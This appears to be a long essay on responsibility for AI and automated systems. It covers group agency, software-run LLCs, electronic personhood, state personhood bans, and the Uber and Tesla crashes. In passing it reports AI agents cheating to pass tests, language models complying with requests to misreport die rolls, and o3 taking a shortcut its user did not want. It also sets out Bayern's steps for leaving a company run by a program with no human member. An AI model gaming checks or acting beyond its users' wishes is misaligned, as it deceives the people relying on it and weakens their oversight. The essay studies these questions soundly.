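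An operator who took every reasonable precaution and whose AI system still cheated has a better excuse than Volkswagen's managers had. But given what we now know about AI agents, it is much harder for an operator to claim that nobody could have expected the cheating. A carmaker that in 2026 gave an AI the goal of passing a test, and checked only whether the car passed, would be negligent in the same way as an employer who lets staff mark their own examinations. There may still be cases in which everyone was careful and nobody is to blame. A later section discusses this kind of responsibility gap.

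Management would also lose its excuse once it learned of the cheat. The defendants in the fifth Braunschweig trial are accused of letting production and sales continue when they knew about the device. This charge does not depend on who invented the device, so it would still make sense if a machine had.

### Vague goals and dishonest people

So far we have assumed that a manager who sets a goal either wants the machine to cheat or does not, but she may also prefer not to think about it. She asks for results, suspects that the machine may get them dishonestly, and is glad not to have to say so. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a task to a machine makes people more willing to cheat in this way.

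The researchers used a common psychological test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll and reports the number, and higher reported numbers earn more money. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six has lied for a small profit. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine report them. The researchers varied how this second group could instruct the machine.

In one version, participants wrote explicit rules for what the machine should report for each number on the die. Anyone who wanted to cheat had to write down the lie, for example "if the die shows two, report six". In another version, they chose a set of earlier reports for the machine to learn from, which could be honest, partly dishonest or dishonest throughout. In a third, they set a goal by turning a dial between accuracy and profit, and the machine worked out what to report.

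About 95 per cent of the people who reported their own rolls were honest. The proportion fell to about 75 per cent among those who wrote rules and to about half among those who chose training data. Among those who set a goal, only 12 to 16 per cent were honest. The pattern was similar whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to do the task themselves.

The likely explanation is that people find it easier to be dishonest when they don't have to spell out the lie. Turning a dial towards profit feels different from writing "report six", although the result may be much the same. Some participants may also have assumed that the experimenters meant them to use the dial and that nobody would mind. The sums were small and no one was hurt, so we can't infer much from the exact percentages about what executives would do with a company's future at stake. But the participants who wrote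 rules were far more honest, and the sums they faced were just as small.

In further experiments, participants gave instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to a language model. They did not consistently request more cheating from models than from people. When asked to cheat as much as possible, human agents often refused, even when refusing cost them money, while the language models, all from 2025 or earlier, usually complied. Adding a warning to the instructions reduced cheating most when it explicitly forbade the particular kind of misreporting, but some models still cheated.

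These results support a better argument for looking at management than either of the two Johnson and Verdicchio give. If we excused people whenever they had set only a goal, we would excuse them just when they are most tempted to be dishonest. They would also lack an engineer who might refuse, a safeguard that Volkswagen's managers had at least in principle.

The experiments do not show what anyone at Volkswagen intended. An executive can ask for a clean, cheap and powerful engine because he believes his engineers can build one. His responsibility depends on what he did when the result looked too good. He could have asked how the engineers had managed it, or had a car's emissions measured on an ordinary road.

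## The company: an agent made of people, and one run by software

Courts sentenced some of Volkswagen's managers, but the company itself paid the fines and compensation. If the company did nothing wrong, fining it only took money from its shareholders, some of whom may have bought their shares after the fraud ended. But if the company itself did wrong, then an agent doesn't need a body or brain of its own.

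Lawyers have long treated companies as legal persons, which can hold rights and duties in their own name. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and sue a customer. Hanson took this as a precedent for holding people and their tools responsible together. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the narrower view that a company can be responsible because it can have judgements and goals that are not simply those of its members. They call such an organisation a group agent.

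### Three directors and three votes

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla, the directors of a haulage firm, vote on three statements. The first, p, is that the brakes on the firm's lorries are badly worn. The second, "if p then q", is that if the brakes are badly worn, the firm should take the lorries off the road. The third, q, is that the firm should take the lorries off the road.

| | p | If p then q | q |
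|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. Ben thinks the brakes are bad but that the mechanics can replace them overnight, so the lorries can keep running. Carla would stop any lorry with bad brakes, but she thinks these brakes are fine. The majority, however, accepts that the brakes are bad, accepts that bad brakes mean the lorries must stop, and rejects stopping them, which is inconsistent.

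The firm therefore has to overrule a majority on at least one question. If it accepts q, it overrules Ben and Carla. If it rejects q and gives up p, it overrules Anna and Ben about the brakes. If it rejects q and gives up "if p then q", it overrules Anna and Carla. Leaving one question open doesn't help, because any two of the majority's answers imply the opposite of the third.

A group that meets once and never acts might leave the contradiction unresolved. But a firm has to either send the lorries out or keep them in, and other people rely on what it has said. If it has told its insurer that the brakes are bad and that lorries with bad brakes should not run, the insurer will expect the firm to keep the lorries in.

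One solution is to vote only on the premises, p and "if p then q", and accept whatever follows. The firm then takes the lorries off the road although two of its three directors think it should not. Another solution is to vote only on q. The lorries then keep running, and the firm has no agreed reason for its decision.

List and Pettit proved that other procedures share this problem with majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it must handle any consistent opinions the members may hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) explains that the members' opinions, taken together, may still determine the group's opinions, but not question by question.

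In extreme cases a group can hold a judgement that none of its members shares. Suppose the firm's rule is to open a new depot if the site is safe, affordable and near a motorway. Anna doubts only that the site is safe, Ben only that it is affordable, and Carla only that it is near a motorway. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so by voting on each condition separately the firm concludes that it should open the depot, even though all three directors think it should not.

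"The firm thinks it should open the depot" cannot then be short for "the directors think so", or even "most of them do". List and Pettit infer that the firm has a judgement of its own. Only the directors and their procedure produce that judgement, so List and Pettit don't suppose that the firm has a mind separate from them.

### From a verdict to an agent

The voting paradox does not by itself show that the firm is an agent. When skating judges combine their marks, the winner may be nobody's first choice, but we don't conclude that the panel has a mind of its own. We also need some reason to think that the firm holds its judgements and acts on them.

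List says an agent has states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. The haulage firm seems to qualify. It keeps a record of its conclusions about the brakes, aims to make a profit, and tells its drivers where to go. If the toll on one road rises, it sends them by another. The skating panel, by contrast, produces a ranking and does nothing further with it.

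List also argues from how social scientists explain events. Economists explain a firm's prices by its aim of making a profit, and international relations scholars treat states as players with strategies. If we cannot explain what a firm does without treating it as an agent, we have a reason to believe it is one, just as we believe in gravity because we need it to do physics. The reason is provisional because a better theory might not treat the firm as an agent. It also applies only to some groups. Nobody needs to attribute a goal to the group of pedestrians who happen to be in a street, and he thinks even workers on strike are individuals acting together, not a further agent.

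Not everyone accepts that social science needs group agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals align their intentions, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. If such an account could explain everything the haulage firm does, List's argument would lose its first premise. But the account would have to explain the depot, which, before the vote, no director intended to open.

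### Three conditions for responsibility

A cat is an agent by List's standard, but nobody holds it responsible for killing a bird. List and Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible. It must face a normatively significant choice, meaning one between options that can be right or wrong. It must have the understanding and access to evidence needed to judge those options. And it must have the control needed to choose between them. List's 2021 version puts more weight on conduct by also requiring that the agent be able to respond appropriately to its own judgements about right and wrong.

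The haulage firm can meet the first two conditions. Sending out lorries with bad brakes may kill somebody, so the choice is significant. The directors can put "It would be wrong to send them out" on the agenda and vote on it like any other item. Many large companies have ethics committees and compliance departments for such questions. Pettit calls a group "conversable" if others can challenge its actions with reasons and expect reasons in return.

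It is harder to show that the firm has control, because the drivers move the lorries. Pettit answers by comparing the firm to water that boils in a sealed flask and cracks it. A particular molecule struck the glass where it broke, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. The firm's roster has a similar effect, because if one driver is ill, another takes the lorry out. The firm therefore controls whether the lorry goes, while the driver controls it on the road.

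Someone may still object that a company can act only if its members do, and that since they are already responsible agents, responsibility for what it does must belong to them. List replies that contributing to a group's action is not the same as performing it. A clerk who types up the roster contributes to the accident, perhaps without knowing that the brakes are bad. List holds that members are responsible for what the group does only if they carried out the action knowingly and willingly, authorised it as directors or owners, or designed the organisation that produced it.

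The people in these roles may together bear less responsibility than the harm seems to call for. List takes an example from Pettit, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures, but after long legal proceedings nobody was held legally responsible to an extent that seemed appropriate. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have made up the shortfall. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) therefore defends making companies liable under civil and even criminal law.

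He holds that the company must meet the three conditions before it can be responsible. He avoids arguing that it must be responsible because there would otherwise be too little blame for the harm. A hurricane may do terrible damage for which nobody is to blame, and that gives us no reason to blame the hurricane.

The reply to the objection is convincing about the clerk but less so about the directors. If the new depot turns out to be unsafe, Ben and Carla can say they never thought the firm should open it. But they voted that the site was safe, and all three directors could see that they were about to open a depot none of them wanted. They could have stopped and discussed it again. List and Pettit's theory allows for this, because designing or keeping a bad procedure is one of the roles that make a member responsible. Still, a careful investigator will often find more individual fault than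 the voting table suggests. The case for also blaming the company is strongest when she has found all the individual fault there is, as may have happened with the ferry.

### From the boardroom to the machine

List thinks the same analysis can apply to artificial intelligence. On his account, whether a system is an agent depends on what it does with its beliefs and goals, not on what it is made of. Brains and committees can both support agency, so there is no obvious reason why electronic circuits could not. He suggests that a company already is an artificial intelligence, one that runs on people instead of chips. If some companies can meet the conditions for responsibility, an AI system could in principle meet them too.

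List anticipates the reply that people must answer for these systems because they design, own and operate them. Parents greatly shape their daughter, but they are not normally responsible for what she does at forty. Likewise, List says, the designers and operators of an AI system are responsible only to the extent that they played one of the same three roles, by knowingly operating it, authorising it or designing it. He does not think that unpredictable behaviour alone excuses them.

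The comparison with a daughter assumes that an AI system can judge for itself, which is the question at issue. Her parents stop being responsible because she has become able to do so. List admits that a large gap remains between having goals and being a moral agent, and in 2021 he did not claim that any existing system had crossed it.

A company also differs from an AI system in that it consists of people, whereas people only design an AI system and set it going. List thinks, as he explains in his notes, that this if anything makes the machine easier to separate from us, since nobody could suppose that its beliefs are just the sum of its designers' beliefs. But the haulage firm can understand reasons because people in it do. When a customer writes to say that running lorries with bad brakes is wrong, the letter has an effect because Anna or Carla reads it and sees the point.

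List replies that it doesn't matter how an organisation responds to reasons, as long as it does, and that a machine might do so in some other way. Perhaps it might, but companies are no evidence of that. They show that a responsible agent need not be a single human being, but leave open whether one could exist with no human beings in it.

Language models make this easier to test than it was in 2021. They will discuss the ethics of worn brakes, so they can at least produce moral judgements in words. List's first condition also requires conduct to match those judgements. In METR's test, however, o3 took a shortcut that, according to its own answers, the user did not want. Such lapses do not prove that the models lack the capacity, since people also act against their better judgement and we still hold them responsible, but they do mean that we need better evidence than a model's answers to moral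 questions.

Punishment raises a similar difficulty. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which is broadly sympathetic to keeping AI personhood possible, points out that penalties deter a company through its people, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. A program fears none of these. The article argues that an AI agent with goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could influence it by taking them away. That would work only if the agent foresaw the penalty and changed its plans in response, and the article acknowledges that nobody yet knows when legal incentives would have this effect.

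List's practical proposal allows for such doubts. He would let an autonomous system make high-stakes decisions only if either the system is fit to be held responsible or a human or corporate representative has taken full responsibility. Either way, there would have to be assets or insurance to pay for any damage. He would also require a recorder like an aircraft's, so that investigators could find out why a system acted as it did. Where we want to use a system but nobody can build one that is fit to be held responsible, he suggests making the owner or operator pay for any harm, even if they were not at fault.

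To make a system responsible, engineers could write moral rules into it or train it on many examples of good decisions. Written rules are easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. Training may come closer to human judgement but is harder to verify. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given these technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also doubts that agreements to transfer liability can fill a responsibility gap without an independent reason for holding the group that takes on the liability responsible.

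### A company with nobody in it

List compares companies with software, but a lawyer may be able to combine the two. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a common form of American business. Its owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts, and an operating agreement lays down how it makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps by which a founder could hand such a company over to a program:

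1. She creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the program determines.
3. She transfers to the company any equipment the program runs on and any rights in the software.
4. She gives up her membership, so that the company has no members at all.

The company could then buy a house, sign contracts and go to court with no human in charge. Bayern notes that the program need not be intelligent. It might only buy and sell computing time. But it would need some way to hire a lawyer, or it would lose any lawsuit by default.

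The dispute is about the fourth step. More than twenty states have based their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) replies that this rule is only a default, which the operating agreement may change or remove. New York's statute allows a company without members to continue for 180 days "or such other period" as its agreement provides.

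The lawyer Matthew Scherer is the main critic of this reading, notably in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer objects that a company run by nobody would violate the intent and structure of the statutes even if their words permit it, and that the courts would therefore stop it. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, wrote that the survival of the human race might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

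Bayern answers that judges and scholars once had similar doubts about companies with a single owner, which are now common. He also questions who would bring the case, since a woman who has sold her house to such a company at a fair price has no obvious claim to get it back merely because she dislikes the buyer. If the courts did insist on members, the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, or give the company thousands of members who can change the agreement only if they all agree. A company set up in one state can generally operate in the others, so a single permissive state might be enough.

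Bayern seems to have the better case on the wording of the uniform act. New York's wording is less clear, because a judge might hold that a "period" has to end. The two-company arrangement avoids that question, and Bayern observes that Scherer seems to accept that little would stop such companies in practice. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, treat it as established that AI systems can lawfully run LLCs in several states without continuous human oversight. Bayern says in Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that such companies already work, and also that everything in law is open to dispute.

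If he is right, a legal person need not be an agent in List and Pettit's sense. The company that trades computing time would be a legal person, even though the program running it follows a few fixed rules and could not judge whether a sale was dishonest. A customer it had cheated could sue it and take whatever money it had, but if she wrote to complain, nobody there would understand her complaint. The only person she could blame would be the founder who designed it, who would no longer be a member.

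### "Electronic persons" in Europe

Bayern's method lets software use a company's legal status. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested going further. It asked the European Commission to explore whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could, in the long run, have their own legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause.

Supporters compared the status to a company's. It would allow owners to insure robots individually and victims to claim damages from the robot itself, but it would not let a robot marry or claim human rights. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, describes the kind of problem they had in mind. Under German law as she explains it, a software agent has no legal capacity to act, so it cannot be liable for breaking a contract. If its operator can show that he breached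 no duty himself, he is not liable either, and the other party bears the loss.

In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission. They wrote that it overestimated what robots could do, and that the company model did not fit because a company has people who represent and direct it. The same difference is a problem for List's analogy. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom List quotes, said that manufacturers were merely trying to escape responsibility for their machines.

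List and Waltermann both answer the last complaint by noting that a company's legal personhood does not excuse its directors, and that a law could hold both a robot and its manufacturer responsible. Waltermann adds that law is a human construction, so legislators may assign legal responsibility to a machine whether or not it "really" acts. Electronic personhood therefore need not shield manufacturers from liability, but a badly drafted law could still let it do so. Suppose a carmaker registered every car as a person with €10,000 of its own, and the law let victims claim only from the car. Someone who lost a leg would get €10,000. Any law creating electronic persons would therefore have to include List's requirement that they have adequate assets or insurance.

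The Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself, in a resolution recommending liability rules, stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on the companies and people who supply and use such systems. Gervais and Nay also prefer to attribute an AI system's actions to the people behind it, which they think achieves what personhood is supposed to.

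### American bans

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI by statute. Idaho was the first, in 2022, with a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. According to AI Frontiers, its supporters were mainly concerned about environmentalism and animal rights, and AI was almost an afterthought. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee became the fourth in April 2026, when its governor signed a bill that excludes AI from the legal definition of a person, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

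By September 2026 legislators had introduced such bills in twelve states, and four of the bills had become law. Oklahoma's had not, though it passed the state's House of Representatives by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Ohio's was in a House committee in the spring. Legislators in Missouri, South Carolina, Washington and Wisconsin have also considered bills. The Wisconsin bill would have barred AI systems from marrying and declared that they are not conscious.

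The sponsors give several reasons. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Thaddeus Claggett of Ohio appeals to the doctrine that only human beings are made in the image of God. Others fear that companies will blame their products for harm. There is also a worry about power, since a capable AI system that could own property might grow very rich, and if AI systems could vote, a company could create as many voters as it liked by copying one.

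Opponents of the bans mostly do not want personhood for today's systems. AI Frontiers says personhood is probably not warranted for current language models, but objects that the bans stop judges from recognising it and could be hard to undo. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold those systems to account. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of the bills, adds that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, so a ban does little to stop companies from using AI as an excuse. It also objects to declaring by statute that AI cannot be conscious, because experts disagree about that and legislators cannot settle the question by voting.

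List distinguishes rights that a being has for its own sake from derivative rights, which serve the interests of others. A university has the right to sign contracts because it could not do its work otherwise, though nobody thinks it suffers when someone breaks one. He thinks a being can have rights for its own sake only if it is conscious or could become so. A legislature could therefore give an AI system a bank account from which to pay damages without deciding whether it has experiences. It could also protect an AI system from cruelty, if there were reason to think it conscious, without letting it own anything. A law that denies AI systems every kind of personhood decides both whether they can own property and whether they have rights for their own sake.

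The laws already in force may also fail to cover the arrangement that is easiest to set up today. AI Frontiers notes that they do not address whether software may run a company. In Bayern's scheme the program needs no personhood, because the company owns the house and signs the contracts. Ohio's stricter bill would prohibit AI systems from holding a leadership position in a business, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). A court applying such a rule would still have to decide how to treat a human director who signs whatever the program recommends.

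## Two car crashes: who acts when a person and a machine share the driving

A director who signs whatever a program recommends is in much the same position as someone at the wheel of a car that drives itself. The program does most of the work, and the person is there to step in if it goes wrong. In two fatal crashes in the United States, the person didn't step in. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. The employee in the driving seat was looking down. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla ran a stop sign while its owner was reaching for his phone. The Tesla hit a parked car, which struck a young couple and killed one of them.

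### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat of a Volvo that Uber had converted to test its driving system. The car had been driving itself around a fixed route for 19 minutes when Elaine Herzberg began to push her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, some way from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later worked out what happened from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

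| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other" and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
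| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

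The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to watch for them.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the impact, it would slow the car gently and sound an alert.

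The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The Volvo braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

Vasquez was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. According to the NTSB, she was watching her personal phone, which streamed a television programme throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said the programme was playing on the passenger seat and she was reading work messages on a second phone. The NTSB estimated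 that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that would have prevented the crash.

### One conviction

The NTSB, which does not assign blame, gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its ineffective oversight of drivers, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine closely when it seldom fails. The list also included Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, probably while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

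Uber had made it easier for a lapse to go unnoticed. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to a single driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

The county prosecutor in Phoenix had previously worked with Uber, so another county's prosecutor reviewed the case against the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. They accused her of negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer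 replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone.

### Two thirds and one third

George McGee's Tesla was an ordinary production car with Autopilot, a set of features that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The driver still has to watch the road throughout. On 25 April 2019, McGee was a few miles from home in Key Largo, on a road where Autopilot's top speed was 45 mph. He pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo had got out of the Chevrolet to look at the sky, as Fortune (2025) reported before the trial. The impact pushed it into them, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

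Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), and the harm to Angulo at $70 million. Tesla owed only its own share of each amount:

0.33 × $59 million = $19.5 million

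0.33 × $70 million = $23.1 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued shortly before the trial, contains most of the evidence on both sides. McGee had told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He testified that he knew reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

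In their case against Tesla, the plaintiffs could point out that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but had neither sounded an alarm nor braked. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was meant for highways, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on anywhere, including on this unlit country road. Autopilot locks out a driver who ignores too many warnings to pay attention, and it had locked McGee out 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did little about it.

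Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the plaintiffs' claims before the trial but let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn customers properly. She also ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life", which made punitive damages possible. Jurors do not write opinions, so nobody can say exactly which evidence persuaded them. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

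After the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and asked for judgment in its favour or a new trial. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. A business coalition argued that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

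### The junior partner

Vasquez had not touched the controls for 19 minutes, so it would be odd to say that she drove into Herzberg. But it would also be odd to say that nobody was driving, because something kept the car in its lane and stopped it at red lights. In "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that such a car does act, but under human supervision, as the junior partner in a collaboration.

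Nyholm distinguishes several levels of agency, each limited to a particular kind of task. An agent at the lowest level pursues goals based on how it represents its surroundings. An agent at the second level also follows certain rules, and one at the third does both under the supervision of someone with the authority to stop it or take over. A responsible agent, at the highest level, can understand criticism of its conduct and either defend that conduct or change it. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car can reach the level of supervised agency but not of responsible agency. He compares it to a child who helps an adult rob a bank. The child may do most of the work, but we blame the adult, who planned the robbery and is in charge.

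A critic may object that partners normally know they are working together. Uber's system did not know that it shared a task with Vasquez, and it could not care whether she was watching. The word "collaboration" does suggest more than Nyholm needs, since his conclusion about responsibility depends only on the car pursuing a goal while a human keeps the authority to overrule it. Someone who thinks the car has no goals could call it a complicated tool and still ask who was supposed to supervise it.

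Like Hanson, Nyholm treats the person and the car as producing the result together, but he does not make the car part of what is morally responsible. He looks for the human partner who is in charge, asking who can start and stop the car, whose wishes it follows, who understands how it works, and who monitors and updates it.

Nyholm's questions help us identify two supervisors for each car, the person in the driving seat and the company. Vasquez could start and stop the Uber car, but Uber chose the route, wrote the software and decided how the car should behave in an emergency. McGee chose his own route and speed, while Tesla decided where Autopilot would work and how it would treat inattentive drivers. The questions don't determine how much blame each supervisor deserves.

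Uber told Vasquez to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and to watch the road. Had she done so, she would have been like Frankfurt's coasting driver, who guides his car by being ready to intervene, and the car would have been moving under her guidance even though its software did the steering. While she was looking down she could not intervene in time, so on this account she was no longer guiding the car. She was at fault because she stopped guiding it when people were relying on her.

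### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks such people tend to take more than their share of the blame. She calls this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of the same name. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

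One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its speed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, which were the focus of much of the public discussion. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when flying was especially difficult.

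The outcome in Tempe fits her description. Uber's engineers designed the delay and its managers removed the second employee, but only Vasquez was convicted. Unlike the pilots, however, she was not struggling to understand a sudden emergency. She would have seen Herzberg in time to brake if she had been looking. It was therefore fair to blame her, though it would not have been if she had watched the road carefully and the brakes had failed. The better complaint is that the engineers and managers were not held criminally responsible as well.

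In Florida, Tesla likewise asked the jury to blame the driver, McGee. That defence had worked in an earlier trial, where the driver had been drinking and was himself suing. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the Florida case was the first in which the victims were bystanders. The jury found McGee mostly at fault but assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that blaming the driver may not work with future juries.

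The outcomes differ partly because one case was criminal and the other civil. A criminal court can decide only whether the people prosecutors have charged are guilty, while a civil jury in Florida can divide fault among several parties. The jury's percentages reflect how badly it thought each party behaved. They don't measure how much each party caused the crash, which might never have happened if McGee had looked up or if the car had braked. Hanson said that when we cannot separate the contributions of people and machines, we should hold the whole responsible. The jurors could not separate the causes precisely either, but they could compare the conduct of a driver who looked away with that of a company that knew drivers did so.

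### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what it would take for people to be in control of a machine that works by itself. Their paper "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018) grew out of a debate about weapons, in which many people agreed that human beings should keep meaningful control but few could say what that was. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in firing a missile, but he hardly controls it in the sense that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

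1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those people have good reason to want it to stop, it should stop.
2. **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what it can do and who recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

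The conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and rules. A car with poor software could satisfy the tracking condition if an alert driver reliably made up for its failings.

In Tempe, the arrangement failed to track the most important reason, which was that a person was in the road. The software could not use that fact because it had not identified her as a person and was not designed to anticipate people crossing there. Vasquez could have used it, but she was not looking. The software did respond to the engineers' sensible wish to avoid braking for false alarms. A system can therefore track its designers' reasons closely and still run somebody over, so it matters which reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean the morally important ones, but their condition does not rank them for an engineer who has to choose between a smooth ride and a cautious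 one.

The tracing condition gives a less definite result. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits and included practice with simulated pedestrians. She knew that her job was to prevent collisions, and to that extent the crash can be traced to her. Uber's managers had caught 18 of their drivers using phones in the ten months or so before the crash. But if the engineers knew about the braking delay and the managers knew about the phones, perhaps nobody fully understood how dangerous the combination was. Uber had no safety manager whose job was to put such facts together. If the tracing condition requires a single person who understood the whole danger, it is doubtful that Uber met it.

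In Key Largo, the Tesla tracked one of McGee's reasons by speeding up when he wanted to go faster. It did not respond to his much stronger reason not to hit anybody, although its sensors had detected the Chevrolet and the pedestrian. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking. If it had, the car was treating light pressure on the pedal as a sign that the driver was paying attention, even though McGee was not.

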